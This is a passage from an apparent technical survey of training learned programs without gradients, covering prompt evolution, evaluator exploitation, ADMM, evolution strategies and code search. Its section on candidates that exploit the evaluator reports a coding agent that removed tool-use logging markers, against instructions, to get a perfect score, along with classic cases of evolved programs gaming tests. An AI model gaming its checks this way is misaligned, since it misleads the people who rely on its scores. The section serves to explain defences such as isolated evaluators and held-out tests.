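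GEPA also shows that keeping diverse prompts helps. It keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one task, unless another prompt scores at least as well on every task. In the help-desk example, it would have kept the version with θ at 0.20. On four of the six tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always built on the prompt with the best average. Recombination, which merges prompts from different lines of descent, was less reliable. It raised the average slightly for GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it for the Qwen model.

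### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

A search method optimises the evaluator's score, which may not match what the evaluator's designer wanted. If the help-desk evaluator counts only wrong replies, a program that never replies gets a perfect score. So does a program with ten branches that each recognise the exact text of one test message. Even the "locked out" branch may have worked only because one test message happened to contain that phrase.

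*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of real cases. Several involve GenProg, a genetic-programming system that repairs faulty software. When researchers used it to fix a sorting program and tested whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. When another evaluator limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

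In a third case, the evaluator compared each program's output with the right answers, which were stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every program in the population a perfect score, though they were plainly broken. An isolated evaluator would have prevented this by running each program in a separate environment, keeping the answers and the scoring code where no program could change them, and treating a missing file as a failure.

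A sudden jump in the score is often the first sign that something is wrong. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller for brakes that stop aircraft landing on a ship. He became suspicious when nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once. These controllers applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero.

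Fixing one loophole in a reward may expose another. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures to jump, so he rewarded the height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved tall bodies instead of jumping. He then rewarded the height of whichever body part had started lowest, and scores improved almost tenfold. Only when he watched the new creatures move did he notice that they were tall poles with heavy heads that fell over and swung their feet into the air.

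Code-evolving systems with modern language models have the same problem. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from making up the results of tools they had not run. The evaluator detected this by looking for markers that the software added to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. One agent achieved the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The best agent that had not done this scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents while the agents edited their code, which made such cheating less common but did not prevent it.

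One such candidate can ruin a search, because its high score makes it a likely parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper, in which a second agent reads the code of every candidate that passes evaluation. If the agent judges that the code exploits the evaluator, the candidate cannot become a parent. The second agent can make mistakes too, so a developer still needs checks that don't depend on its judgement.

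Held-out tests, which play no part in the search, are one such check. A help-desk program that had memorised its ten test messages would do no better than before on a hundred new ones. Google tested the data-centre formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and kept half of the matrix sizes in the Gemini project for a final test. If a developer repeatedly uses the held-out score to choose between candidates, those tests become part of the search and the developer needs new ones.

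It also helps to score candidates on several measures and to limit what they can affect. The help-desk company could count unanswered messages as well as wrong replies. Google's data-centre formula only ranks machines that other software has already found suitable, so a bad formula can waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine that can't run it. In the matrix project, the evaluator rounded each candidate's numbers to the nearest whole or half number before checking them, so a method that was only approximately right would fail.

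These checks can still miss programs that behave differently during a test. Charles Ofria studied small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment, but copying rates in the main population eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He changed the inputs to match those in the main environment. Some tasks sped up copying, and programs then evolved to do these tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

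## Training with ADMM

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) splits a program into steps, turns each step into a small problem with a known solution, and solves these problems in turn until the steps are consistent with one another. It can handle a step without a derivative if the trainer can solve that step's problem another way, for example by comparing two cases. But the trainer needs a formula for every step, whereas evolution strategies and genetic algorithms need only a score for the whole program.

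ADMM was one of the four methods on Chollet's 2017 list. The versions that avoid ordinary gradients have worked only on fairly small networks. A newer version has trained language models with over a billion parameters, but it uses backpropagation.

### Copies and penalties

A network with one hidden layer between its input and output first multiplies the input x by weights W₁ to get a list of numbers called pre-activations. It applies a function h, such as ReLU or a hard threshold, to each pre-activation to get the activations, then multiplies those by weights W₂. The output is W₂·h(W₁x), which backpropagation differentiates starting from the output and working backward.

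Taylor, Burmeister and colleagues (2016), in *Training Neural Networks Without Gradients*, store the intermediate results as separate variables: z₁ for the pre-activations, a₁ for the activations and z₂ for the output. Every training example has its own set of these copies, and the trainer may give them any values. They describe a real network only if z₁ = W₁x, a₁ = h(z₁) and z₂ = W₂a₁. The method starts with random copies that break all three rules and adds a penalty for each violation. It minimises

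loss(z₂, y) + λ·z₂ + β‖z₂ − W₂a₁‖² + γ‖a₁ − h(z₁)‖² + β‖z₁ − W₁x‖².

Here y is the right answer, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and β and γ set the strength of the penalties. The multiplier λ is a list of numbers that makes the output rule exact. Each additional hidden layer adds two penalties of the same kind.

Minimising this expression over everything at once would be as hard as the original problem. But if all the variables except one group stay fixed, the best values for that group are easy to find:

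1. **Weights.** W₁ appears only in the last penalty, so the best W₁ is the least-squares fit that predicts z₁ from x. This is ordinary linear regression. The best W₂ likewise predicts z₂ from a₁, and its formula is W₂ = z₂a₁ᵀ(a₁a₁ᵀ)⁻¹.
2. **Activations.** a₁ appears in two penalties, both quadratic. The best compromise is the solution of a set of linear equations, a₁ = (βW₂ᵀW₂ + γI)⁻¹(βW₂ᵀz₂ + γh(z₁)), where I is the identity matrix.
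3. **Pre-activations.** h acts on each entry separately, so each entry of z₁ is a problem with one unknown. If a is the activation copy and v is the incoming value from W₁x, the trainer minimises γ(a − h(z))² + β(z − v)². The entries of z₂ are also separate problems, with the loss and the multiplier in place of the first term.
4. **Multiplier.** The trainer adds β(z₂ − W₂a₁) to λ.

One sweep updates the hidden layer's weights, activations and pre-activations, then the output layer's weights and pre-activations, and finally λ. Because the sweep runs from the first layer to the last, information about the right answers moves back only about one layer per sweep.

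The multiplier is needed because the loss keeps pulling z₂ away from the value that the weights produce. Suppose the loss is (z − 1)², β is 1, and the weights produce 0.5. With the penalty alone, the best z is 0.75, so z would stay there. The multiplier accumulates the disagreement, so z moves to 0.69, then 0.64, and eventually to 0.5. In a real run, the weights also change, which moves the value they produce towards z.

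Standard ADMM would use a multiplier for every rule. Taylor and colleagues found this highly unstable, so they used only one, on the output layer, which makes their method closer to Bregman iteration, a related technique. They also ran several sweeps before switching the multiplier on.

### Switching on a threshold unit

Suppose h is a hard threshold that gives 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. For one training example, a hidden unit has an incoming value of −0.3, so its activation is 0. The unit's weight in the output layer is 1, and the output copy is 1.6. With both penalties at 1, step 2 sets the activation copy to 0.8, halfway between the unit's current activation and 1.6.

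Step 3 then compares the best pre-activation on each side of the threshold:

| Choice | Best z | Penalty on the activation | Penalty on the incoming value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the unit off | −0.3 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Switch it on | 0 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0 + 0.3)² = 0.09 | 0.13 |

Switching the unit on gives a lower objective value, so z becomes 0. The derivative of h at −0.3 is zero, so backpropagation would not have changed anything. ADMM finds the change because it directly compares the unit being on with it being off. For ReLU, it similarly compares the best negative value with the best positive one. For smooth curves, Taylor and colleagues suggest a table of precomputed answers, which is practical because each answer depends on only two numbers.

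The decision depends on the penalty weights β and γ. If β were 10 instead of 1, the penalty for switching on would be 0.94 and the unit would stay off. With β at 1 and γ at 10, the values Taylor and colleagues used in all their experiments, the unit would switch on even at an incoming value of −2.4.

So far only the copy has changed, so the next step is to update the weight. Suppose the unit has a single weight of −0.3 and the training set has two examples, with inputs of 1 and 2. The first is the example above. The second has an incoming value of −0.6 and an activation copy of 0.5, so switching the unit on gains nothing and its z stays at −0.6. The least-squares fit to the two pre-activations, 0 and −0.6, is a weight of −0.24. If the activation copies stay the same, each further sweep shrinks the weight by another fifth. The weight is −0.03 after ten sweeps, but it never reaches zero.

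The finished network contains only the weights, not the copies, so it would compute −0.03 for the first example and leave the unit off, although the training copy has been on since the first sweep. A small margin solves the problem here. If step 3 sets z to 0.01 instead of 0, the weight turns positive after 16 sweeps.

### The 2016 experiments

Taylor and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up training on large clusters of processors. Each step of stochastic gradient descent processes only a little data, which is too little work to divide among thousands of cores. ADMM takes far fewer steps and processes all the data in each one. Each core keeps the copies for its own examples and updates them without communicating with the other cores. For the weights, it sends only the products zaᵀ and aaᵀ, whose size depends on the width of the layer and not on the number of examples. A central machine adds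 up these products and solves for the weights.

The first test was to tell photographs of the house number 0 from those of 2, using 120,290 training examples and hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. The second was to detect signs of the Higgs boson in 10.5 million simulated particle collisions, using one hidden layer of 300 units. ADMM ran on 1,024 cores of a supercomputer in the first test and 7,200 in the second, while the other methods ran on graphics processors. L-BFGS and conjugate gradients are gradient methods that use the whole data set at every step.

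| Time to reach the target accuracy | House numbers (95%) | Higgs (64%) |
|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 13.3 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| L-BFGS | 3.3 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Conjugate gradients | 10.1 seconds | 44 minutes |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 28.3 seconds | not reached in 7 hours |

The Higgs result is less impressive than it looks because the target of 64% was low. According to a footnote, L-BFGS went on to reach 75%, and no other method beat the 64% benchmark. The house-number result for stochastic gradient descent is also uncertain, because a figure caption gives 8.2 seconds instead of 28.3. Both networks used ReLU, so the experiments did not test hard thresholds. Taylor and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. It showed that the method can use thousands of cores efficiently, but gave little reason to expect better networks.

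### Versions with convergence proofs

The 2016 method had no proof that it would converge, and its matrix inverses require a lot of computation in wide layers. That computation grows with the cube of the layer's width, so a layer of 4,096 units takes about 2,500 times as much as one of 300.

*A Convergent ADMM Framework for Efficient Neural Network Training* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2021) addresses both problems with a method called dlADMM. Each round updates the layers from last to first, then from first to last. Starting at the last layer lets information from the output reach the early layers quickly. To avoid the inverses, dlADMM takes a gradient step on the penalties that involve the current group of variables, so the computation grows with the square of the width. Wang, Li and Zhao still describe ADMM as gradient-free, which is true only in the sense that no derivative passes through the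 whole network, because each step differentiates a simple quadratic expression within one layer or between neighbouring layers.

They prove that dlADMM converges to a critical point of the penalised problem, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. This point may not be a good solution, and the hidden layers' copies may still disagree there. The proof requires a smooth loss and an output penalty, ρ, more than twice the constant that bounds how quickly the slope of the loss can change. It also requires the best pre-activation to change continuously with the other variables. A hard threshold violates this condition. In the example above, moving the incoming value from −0.78 to −0.77 makes the best z jump from −0.78 to 0.

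The experiments on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing used networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. With ρ at 1, training converged, as the theorem predicts. With ρ at 0.000001 it diverged, but the researchers used that value for their accuracy tests. In those tests dlADMM was more accurate than most of the competing methods, but Adam, a standard gradient method, did about 4% better. dlADMM was also tested on five data sets of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. It was the most accurate method on four of them, by at most about one percentage point.

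An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Toward Model Parallelism for Deep Neural Network based on Gradient-free ADMM Framework* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2020), trains the layers in parallel. It uses separate variables for one layer's output and the next layer's input, with a multiplier at each boundary to bring them together. A separate worker can then update each layer without waiting for its neighbours. In backpropagation, each layer has to wait for the sensitivities from the layer after it.

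Their method, pdADMM, ran about ten times as fast as the same method with the layers updated one by one. In a network with 19 hidden layers of 2,400 units, a pass through the digit data took 62.5 seconds instead of 767. These times do not compare pdADMM with backpropagation. In the accuracy tests, pdADMM came second to Adam on three data sets and first on three others, which the researchers had reduced to two or three classes. The gradient methods processed all the data at every step, which is not how engineers normally run them, so the tests probably understate what they can do.

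The convergence proof for pdADMM does not require the loss to be smooth, but it limits how steeply the activation function can rise, which again excludes a hard threshold. For ReLU, it also requires the penalty between layers to be more than four times the penalty within them. The experiments set the two penalties equal, and training still converged in the runs that tested this, so the condition may not be necessary.

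Xu, Bao and Xing (2022), in *Convergence Rates of Training Deep Neural Networks via Alternating Minimization Methods*, derive convergence rates for such methods. They assume that the objective falls by enough over a fixed number of sweeps, though it may rise in between. They also assume its slope does not become too small relative to its remaining distance from the final value. Depending on how small the slope gets, that distance shrinks either by a constant factor, like the weight in the two-example case above, or more slowly, as a power of the number of sweeps. These rates apply only once training is close to its limit, and they do not measure the resulting network's accuracy. The activation functions the paper lists as meeting the slope condition, such as the sigmoid, have no jumps.

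### Spiking networks

Hard thresholds are central to spiking neural networks, which imitate how brain cells fire. Each unit has a potential that builds up as signals arrive and leaks away over time. When the potential passes a threshold, the unit sends a spike (a 1 instead of a 0) and its potential drops. Special chips can run these networks on very little energy. Engineers usually train them with surrogate gradients, as *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes.

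Perin, Bidini and colleagues (2025) used ADMM instead in *ADMM-Based Training for Spiking Neural Networks*. They gave every unit a copy of its potential and its spike at every time step, and penalised violations of the rules for building up, leaking and firing. They first solved for each potential ignoring the threshold, then used an if-else test like the one in the table above to check whether moving the potential across it would lower the total penalty. If a unit had to fire, they placed its potential slightly above the threshold.

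The test used recordings of handwritten digits from a sensor that registers changes in brightness. The networks had 512 units per layer and were trained on only 200 examples, each with 150 time steps. After 1,000 sweeps, a network with one hidden layer classified about 98.6% of the training examples correctly. Accuracy fell to about 86% with two hidden layers and dropped further with more. Because these are training scores, they don't show how well the networks would classify new examples.

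The decline happened mainly because the copies did not agree closely enough. Rounding the spike copies to 0 or 1 made training unstable, so Perin and colleagues let them take any value in between. The finished network, however, can only send whole spikes, and small errors in the potentials add up over layers and time steps. The copies make each update simple, but bringing thousands of them into agreement is slow. Taylor and colleagues had predicted that networks with loops over time would pose no difficulty for ADMM, because the copies separate the time steps. Perin and colleagues expect penalties that adapt during training to help, along with Anderson acceleration, a technique for speeding up convergence.

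### ADMM for large language models

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preconditioned Inexact Stochastic ADMM for Deep Models*, consider the layer-by-layer versions impractical for large tasks because they need the whole data set for every update and must invert matrices. Their method, PISA, divides the data instead of the network. Each portion of the data has its own copy of all the weights, and penalties and multipliers pull the copies towards a shared version.

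To update a copy, PISA draws a small batch from that portion and computes the gradient of the network's loss in the usual way. It is therefore a gradient method, despite the name ADMM, and its convergence proof assumes that the loss is differentiable. Like plain gradient descent, it could not train the help-desk program's threshold.

PISA did well as a gradient method. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models with 125 million, 330 million and 1.5 billion parameters on web text. One variant reached a lower loss on held-out text than Muon and three other recent optimisers, and its lead grew with the size of the model. Another variant did especially well when the portions of data differed greatly. When each of ten machines held examples of only one handwritten digit, it reached 95% accuracy, compared with 54% for the best of four established methods.

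Leading developers have not reported using ADMM for pretraining. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 language models with the highest scores on one index. Every pretraining optimiser their developers had disclosed was a variant of Adam or Muon.

### Signs that training is failing

The total objective can hide disagreement between the copies. In the spiking network with two hidden layers, the objective levelled off after about 200 sweeps, but the loss was still falling when the run ended at sweep 1,000. The output layer followed its rule almost exactly once its multiplier was switched on, but the hidden layers did not. A trainer should log the disagreement for each layer separately, and should occasionally discard the copies, run the network with its weights alone, and compare the two losses. If the loss is low with the copies and high without them, the weights have not learned what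 the copies contain.

Poorly chosen penalties can cause this. Penalties that are too weak let the copies drift apart, while ones that are too strong slow learning by keeping the copies close to what the current weights produce. Repeating a short run with each penalty ten times larger and ten times smaller shows how much the result depends on them. Suitable values may differ between data sets. With ρ at 0.001, dlADMM converged on two of the data sets of linked items but diverged on a third.

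Small batches cause a different problem, because the least-squares step ignores the previous weights and finds the best weights for the current examples alone. With 100 examples and 512 inputs to a layer, infinitely many sets of weights fit the copies perfectly, and the formula's solution may undo what the layer learned from earlier batches. The trainer can avoid this by adding up the products zaᵀ and aaᵀ over all batches before solving for the weights, as Taylor and colleagues did across cores.

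ADMM must still store the copies. The spiking experiment needed 153,600 copies per hidden layer for each training example, so 10,000 examples would need about 1.5 billion per layer, compared with only 262,144 weights between two hidden layers. If memory runs out while the network is still small, the copies are probably the reason.

### Where ADMM fits

ADMM suits systems made of a fixed series of layers in which each piece can be solved with little compute. Threshold and spiking units qualify because the trainer can check both sides of the jump. Units that round their output to a few levels also qualify, since the trainer can find the best pre-activation for each level and keep the one with the lowest objective value. Rounded weights are harder because the least-squares step would have to choose many whole numbers together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number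 of weights.

The help-desk program uses a threshold unit with pre-activation s − θ to choose a table, and the loss depends only on that unit's output. ADMM could therefore adjust θ and the scoring network's weights together, without smoothing the choice or computing both replies.

ADMM suits transformers less well. Their attention layers multiply activations by one another and use a softmax, which ties many entries together, so the trainer can no longer solve for them one at a time.

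ADMM can handle a loop if the number of rounds is fixed, as in the spiking network, where each time step has its own copies. If the program decides when to stop, changing the weights can change how many copies are needed. Data structures are a problem because a penalty needs a measure of distance, and there is no obvious one for two hash tables or two file systems.

The case against ADMM is clearest for calls to outside tools. Suppose an agent sends a query to a search engine and gets an unhelpful page. To update the query, the trainer would have to find one that returns a better page and differs as little as possible from the original. No formula gives that query, so the trainer would have to try queries and score the results, as in the search methods of the previous two sections.

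## What search costs and how to choose a method

A search method gets one number from each run of a program, while a backward pass through a network with a billion parameters yields a billion numbers and takes only about twice as much computation as a run. On the hardest problems, this difference makes search too slow to be practical for large networks. Yet Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models with billions of parameters using only 30 noisy copies per step. The amount of computation search needs depends heavily on whether it starts from a well-trained network.

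### How the number of runs grows

The two-parameter network from the beginning had a gradient of −1.2 for w and −0.6 for b. Suppose the trainer can't compute this gradient, and instead moves both parameters by the same small amount and measures how fast the loss changes. If both go up, the rate is −1.8, and the estimate is −1.8 for each parameter. If w goes up and b goes down, the rate is −0.6, and the estimate is −0.6 for w and 0.6 for b. The average of the two estimates is the true gradient, but each estimate alone is off by a distance equal to the gradient's length.

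Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, give the general formula. With d parameters and n random directions of this kind, the expected squared error is the squared length of the gradient multiplied by (d − 1)/n. This factor is 1 for two parameters and one direction, as in the example, and about 33 million for a billion parameters and 30 directions.

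To keep the error constant, the trainer has to increase the number of directions in proportion to d. Each run of a larger network also takes more computation, so the computation per step grows with the square of the network's size. The trainer could instead accept a poor estimate and take very short steps. *Memory Savings at What Cost?* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds in which the longest safe step shrinks roughly in proportion to n/d, so training needs more steps.

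Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved in 2017 that on convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped, random search usually needs at most about d times as many steps as gradient descent, where d is the number of parameters. John Duchi and colleagues had shown in 2015 that this factor is close to the best possible, because for some noisy convex problems every method that learns only from loss values needs about d times as many evaluations.

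These bounds describe the hardest problems of their kind, in which every parameter holds a separate piece of information about the answer. If only 100 of a billion parameters affect the loss, the number of runs depends on those 100, even if the trainer doesn't know which they are. The theorems also concern convex losses, and a neural network's loss isn't convex, so they show what can happen but don't predict the result for a particular model.

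### One ES step in a model with seven billion parameters

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) work out how much of an ES step is useful. They split each copy's noise into a part along the reward gradient and a part at right angles to it.

The part of each copy's noise along the gradient has a random size u, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the reward changes linearly over the distance the noise covers, a copy's reward depends only on u, and its standardised reward Z equals u. The copy then contributes Z·u = u² along the gradient, which averages 1. After multiplying by the step size α, the model moves α along the gradient on average, however many copies there are.

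The part at right angles has d − 1 components that have nothing to do with the reward. Averaging over N copies cancels some of this movement, and its typical length is

α√((d − 1)/N).

With seven billion parameters, 30 copies and the α of 0.0005 that Qiu and colleagues used, the model moves 0.0005 in the useful direction and about 7.6 in random directions, which is about 15,000 times as far.

Spread over seven billion parameters, though, a movement of 7.6 changes each one by only about 0.00009. Whether this does any damage depends on the curvature of the reward. Moving in a direction where the reward is flat costs nothing, while in a direction where it curves downward, the loss of reward grows with the square of the distance. If G is the length of the gradient and C is the downward curvature added up over all directions, the expected gain from one step is at most

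αG − α²C/(2N).

More copies shrink the second term but don't increase the first, so extra copies stop helping once the second term is small. When Dailey and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sudoku, the average gain per step levelled off at about 30 copies, although the step kept getting shorter as they added more. A trainer doesn't need an accurate gradient if most random directions are harmless.

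### How a model improves while every copy gets worse

Dailey and colleagues trained that Qwen model for 500 steps on Sudoku, and separately on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. Early in each run, some noisy copies scored better than the parent, the unaltered model from which each step starts. Later the share of better copies fell to zero, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened with another language model and with a 60,000-parameter network trained from random weights to recognise handwritten digits.

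The formula above helps explain this. A copy carries the full noise of scale σ, so curvature lowers its reward by σ²C/2 on average. The combined step is much shorter, and its penalty is only α²C/(2N). If σ is twice α and there are 30 copies, a copy's penalty is 120 times that of the combined step. So if the copies score 12 points below the parent on average, the random movement in the update lowers the parent's score by only about 0.1 points, which the useful movement can easily offset.

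The bad copies still contain information about which direction to move the parameters. In seven billion dimensions, random noise vectors all have nearly the same length, with a typical difference of about one part in 118,000. If the curvature is spread over many directions, every copy loses about the same amount of reward. Subtracting the mean reward removes this shared loss and leaves differences that depend on the direction of the noise.

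To test this, Dailey and colleagues evaluated 300 noise directions at several scales. Directions that did relatively well with large noise mostly did relatively well with small noise too, even where all the large-noise copies were worse than the parent. Noise scales of 0.0001 and 0.00025 produced some copies that beat the parent, but training made less progress than with 0.001. At such small scales, tiny changes in the weights flip a few answers almost at random, and the resulting changes in reward hide the differences between directions. Taking a step of normal length towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than using the weighted average.

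The main experiments scored every copy on all 800 training problems, which strengthens the effect, because with smaller batches more copies beat the parent by luck. Still, a trainer who stops or reduces σ as soon as no copy beats the parent may be abandoning a good run. Scoring the parent as well takes one extra evaluation per step and shows whether it is still improving.

### Useful variants near pretrained weights

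At the start of fine-tuning, many random changes improve a large model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise to Qwen models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and tested the copies on reasoning tasks. Larger models had a larger share of copies that outperformed the original. Most of these copies were specialists, and the noise that helped most with one task often hurt performance on others.

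Gan and Isola built a very simple training method, RandOpt, on this finding. It tests several thousand noisy copies of a model once each, keeps the best 50, and combines their answers by vote. With the same training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models with up to eight billion parameters. On 200 processors, it brought an OLMo model with seven billion parameters to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes.

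Much of the benefit comes from voting, which multiplies the computation for each answer by 50. The other methods usually gave one answer each in the comparison. When PPO, GRPO and ES could also vote over 50 answers, they reached about 79% on Countdown. The improvements are also partly superficial. On grade-school word problems, RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points by putting already correct answers into the required format, and 12.3 points by solving problems the original model had got wrong. A large part of GRPO's gains also came from formatting.

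Gan and Isola's *Iterative RandOpt* (2026) removes the need to vote. After each search, backpropagation trains a single model on the best copies' written solutions, and the next search starts from that model. The method therefore combines search with gradient training. After four rounds, an OLMo model scored 92.9% on the word problems, while ES levelled off just below 89% with the same amount of computation.

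Random weights have no such neighbourhood. When Gan and Isola started RandOpt from an untrained network, it stayed near zero at every model size. It also failed to improve a pretrained model with only 0.1 billion parameters. They reproduced the contrast with a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Before training, adding noise to the weights barely changed the shape of its predictions. After training on several kinds of curve, the noisy copies produced many different continuations, and some of them fitted a new line well. When the network had trained only on straight lines, noise did not help because the network already predicted the test line almost perfectly.

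If a newly assembled learned program contains a pretrained language model, search can exploit the variants near that model's weights. Parts that start from random settings have no comparable variants nearby.

### Training from random weights

Chaubard and colleagues used search methods to train recurrent language models with about 8.4 million parameters from scratch. Each method had about 150 hours of processor time. They measured test loss in nats per byte, where a nat is about 1.44 bits and lower is better. Random search reached 2.00 with either 64 or 1,024 directions per step, because using more directions gave better estimates but left time for fewer steps. Their version of EGGROLL, the ES method with rank-one noise, reached 2.21.

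They did better, reducing the loss to 1.76, by splitting the network in two, training each half on its own share of the text, and scoring the halves separately. Separate scores prevent noise in one half from disturbing the measurement for the other, as it does with a single score. In a test with four parts, separate scores reduced the squared error of the gradient estimate by a factor of 4.02, almost exactly the 4.00 that the theory predicts.

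An engineer can apply the same idea to a learned program by scoring each module separately wherever its work can be judged on its own. However, the modules then no longer learn to work together, and the benefit may fade. After four million updates, the separately scored parts gained only about 0.0003 nats per byte over jointly scored ones during the next 10,000 updates.

#### Adding noise to activations

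Another way to reduce the number of dimensions is to add noise to a layer's outputs instead of its weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so noise on its outputs has far fewer components. Once the trainer has estimated how an output should change, it calculates the change for each weight by multiplying that estimate by the input that the weight multiplies. In *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) discuss the advantages of adding noise to weights and to outputs in networks built directly in hardware.

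*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to pretrain transformers, with different noise at every token. One forward pass over thousands of tokens therefore tests thousands of small changes without building thousands of copies of the model. The method compares the loss with and without the noise and uses different rewards for different types of layer.

Dust approaches backpropagation's performance when the population is very large, and in several settings does better, but Dahal and colleagues say this takes "substantially more compute". A model with 243 million parameters also did better than one 120 times smaller at most population sizes, which is further evidence that parameter count alone can exaggerate the difficulty of the search. Dahal and colleagues extrapolate that Dust has an advantage of 1,000 to 10,000 times over a transformer version of EGGROLL. This comparison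 doesn't measure EGGROLL under the conditions Sarkar and colleagues chose, because they used a recurrent model in their own test of training from scratch.

How well Dust compares with backpropagation depends on the optimiser. Q Labs' *Noise* (2026) gives the rules and results of a public contest that the group behind Dust set up. It reports that Dust matches backpropagation with plain stochastic gradient descent but falls behind when both use AdamW, a version of Adam. The contest fixes a model with 37.7 million parameters and a training set of 10 million tokens, and bans any backward pass.

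Dust took 1.76 hours to reach the contest's target loss of 4.2. Within ten days, outside entrants had cut the time to 1.6 seconds. In a separate track with no time limit, they lowered the best loss from 4.167 to 3.676, below the 3.769 that backpropagation reached with Adam. Backpropagation still does better when it uses the same optimiser as the best entry.

The biggest advance came from replacing random noise with a complete set of test patterns that measures the effect of every unit at every token. Another entry measures the effects once at the top of the network and passes them down to each block. These techniques depend even more on the structure of a transformer than Dust does. Q Labs warns that most of the records are refinements tuned to this setting. The setting is unusual, with only about one training token for every four parameters, so the results don't show whether the methods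 would remain competitive in a normal pretraining run.

An arbitrary learned program lacks the structure that makes Dust efficient. Dust depends on each weight multiplying a known input and feeding a known output, and a branch or a database query has no equivalent. It also benefits from a separate loss for every token. If a coding agent worked for fifty rounds and got a single pass or fail at the end, thousands of changes would have to share one score.

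### When backpropagation is available

The usual argument for using search on an ordinary network is that it takes less memory than backpropagation. Checkpointing, a version of backpropagation that stores only some intermediate values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, narrows the gap. Panchal and colleagues found that earlier studies of search on language models left checkpointing out of their comparisons.

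They fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters to sort news articles into four categories. Besides search, they tested forward-mode differentiation, which computes the exact slope of the loss along a random direction without a backward pass.

| Method | Memory | Total computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | 11.7 GB | 1 | 94.2% |
| Search, one direction per step | 6.0 GB | 3.9 times | 73.6% |
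| Search, ten directions in turn | 6.0 GB | 37 times | 86.7% |
| Forward mode, one direction | 12.2 GB | 3.2 times | 80.5% |

One step of search took about a third less computation than one step of checkpointed backpropagation, but search needed 8,700 steps and backpropagation only 1,500. Backpropagation also did better on the six other tasks in text and image understanding. The conditions should have suited search, since the trainers changed only adapters, which are small additions to the model, rather than all of its weights. Search needed only a little over half as much memory, which could make it the better choice on a small machine, although Panchal and colleagues describe the memory use as comparable.

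Adaptive optimisers caused some of the trouble. On mathematics problems, the slopes measured by forward mode stayed within a stable range under plain gradient descent but grew eight- to tenfold under AdamW. A rare, very large estimate affects the optimiser's running averages for many steps, which can start a feedback loop. Similar problems might explain why Dust does worse with AdamW. A trainer whose search becomes unstable should try a plain optimiser before spending compute on more directions.

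These results are consistent with those in which ES beat reinforcement learning. Panchal and colleagues trained on labelled answers, for which backpropagation gives the exact gradient of a smooth loss. On Countdown, the reward had no useful derivative, so both ES and its competitors had to learn from scored answers.

Panchal and colleagues call it misguided to use search on differentiable models. They also doubt that search helps much with black boxes, because someone without access to gradients usually can't change the weights or obtain the loss. That is true of an outside customer, but the developer of a program with a hard branch has full access to the weights and the scores and no derivative to compute. Panchal and colleagues don't rule out search for such non-differentiable tasks.

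### How many programs a search for code must try

Searching for code gets harder in a different way, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. If a language has m basic operations, there are mᵏ possible sequences of k operations. With 50 operations, there are about 312 million programs of length 5 and about 10¹⁷ of length 10. A computer that tests a million programs per second would take about five minutes to test every program of length 5 and about 3,100 years to test every program of length 10.

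A language model that proposes likely operations shrinks the search. Suppose only one program of k operations works, and the model picks the right operation with probability p at every position. A complete attempt succeeds with probability pᵏ, so the search needs 1/pᵏ attempts on average.

| Chance of the right operation | Attempts for length 10 | Attempts for length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (random choice among 50) | 10¹⁷ | 10³⁴ |
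| 20% | 10 million | 10¹⁴ |
| 50% | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 90% | 3 | 8 |

The number still grows exponentially with length, but with a smaller base. If the solution needs one unusual operation, and the model assigns it a probability of 0.1% instead of 50%, the search also takes 500 times as long. Learned proposers therefore help most when the solution resembles code the model was trained on.

Partial scores can help even more. If the evaluator could confirm each correct operation as soon as the search added it, finding a program of length 10 would take about 500 attempts with random choices, or 20 with a model that is right half the time. Real evaluators are rarely this informative, but evolutionary search depends on some partial feedback because it builds on programs that are only partly right. A library of subroutines also helps by making programs shorter. If three calls replace ten operations,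 and the library brings the number of choices at each step to 60, there are 216,000 programs to try.

Before starting a search, an engineer should estimate how long it will take by multiplying the time for one evaluation by a realistic number of attempts. The number of attempts matters less when each one is quick.

### Choosing a method

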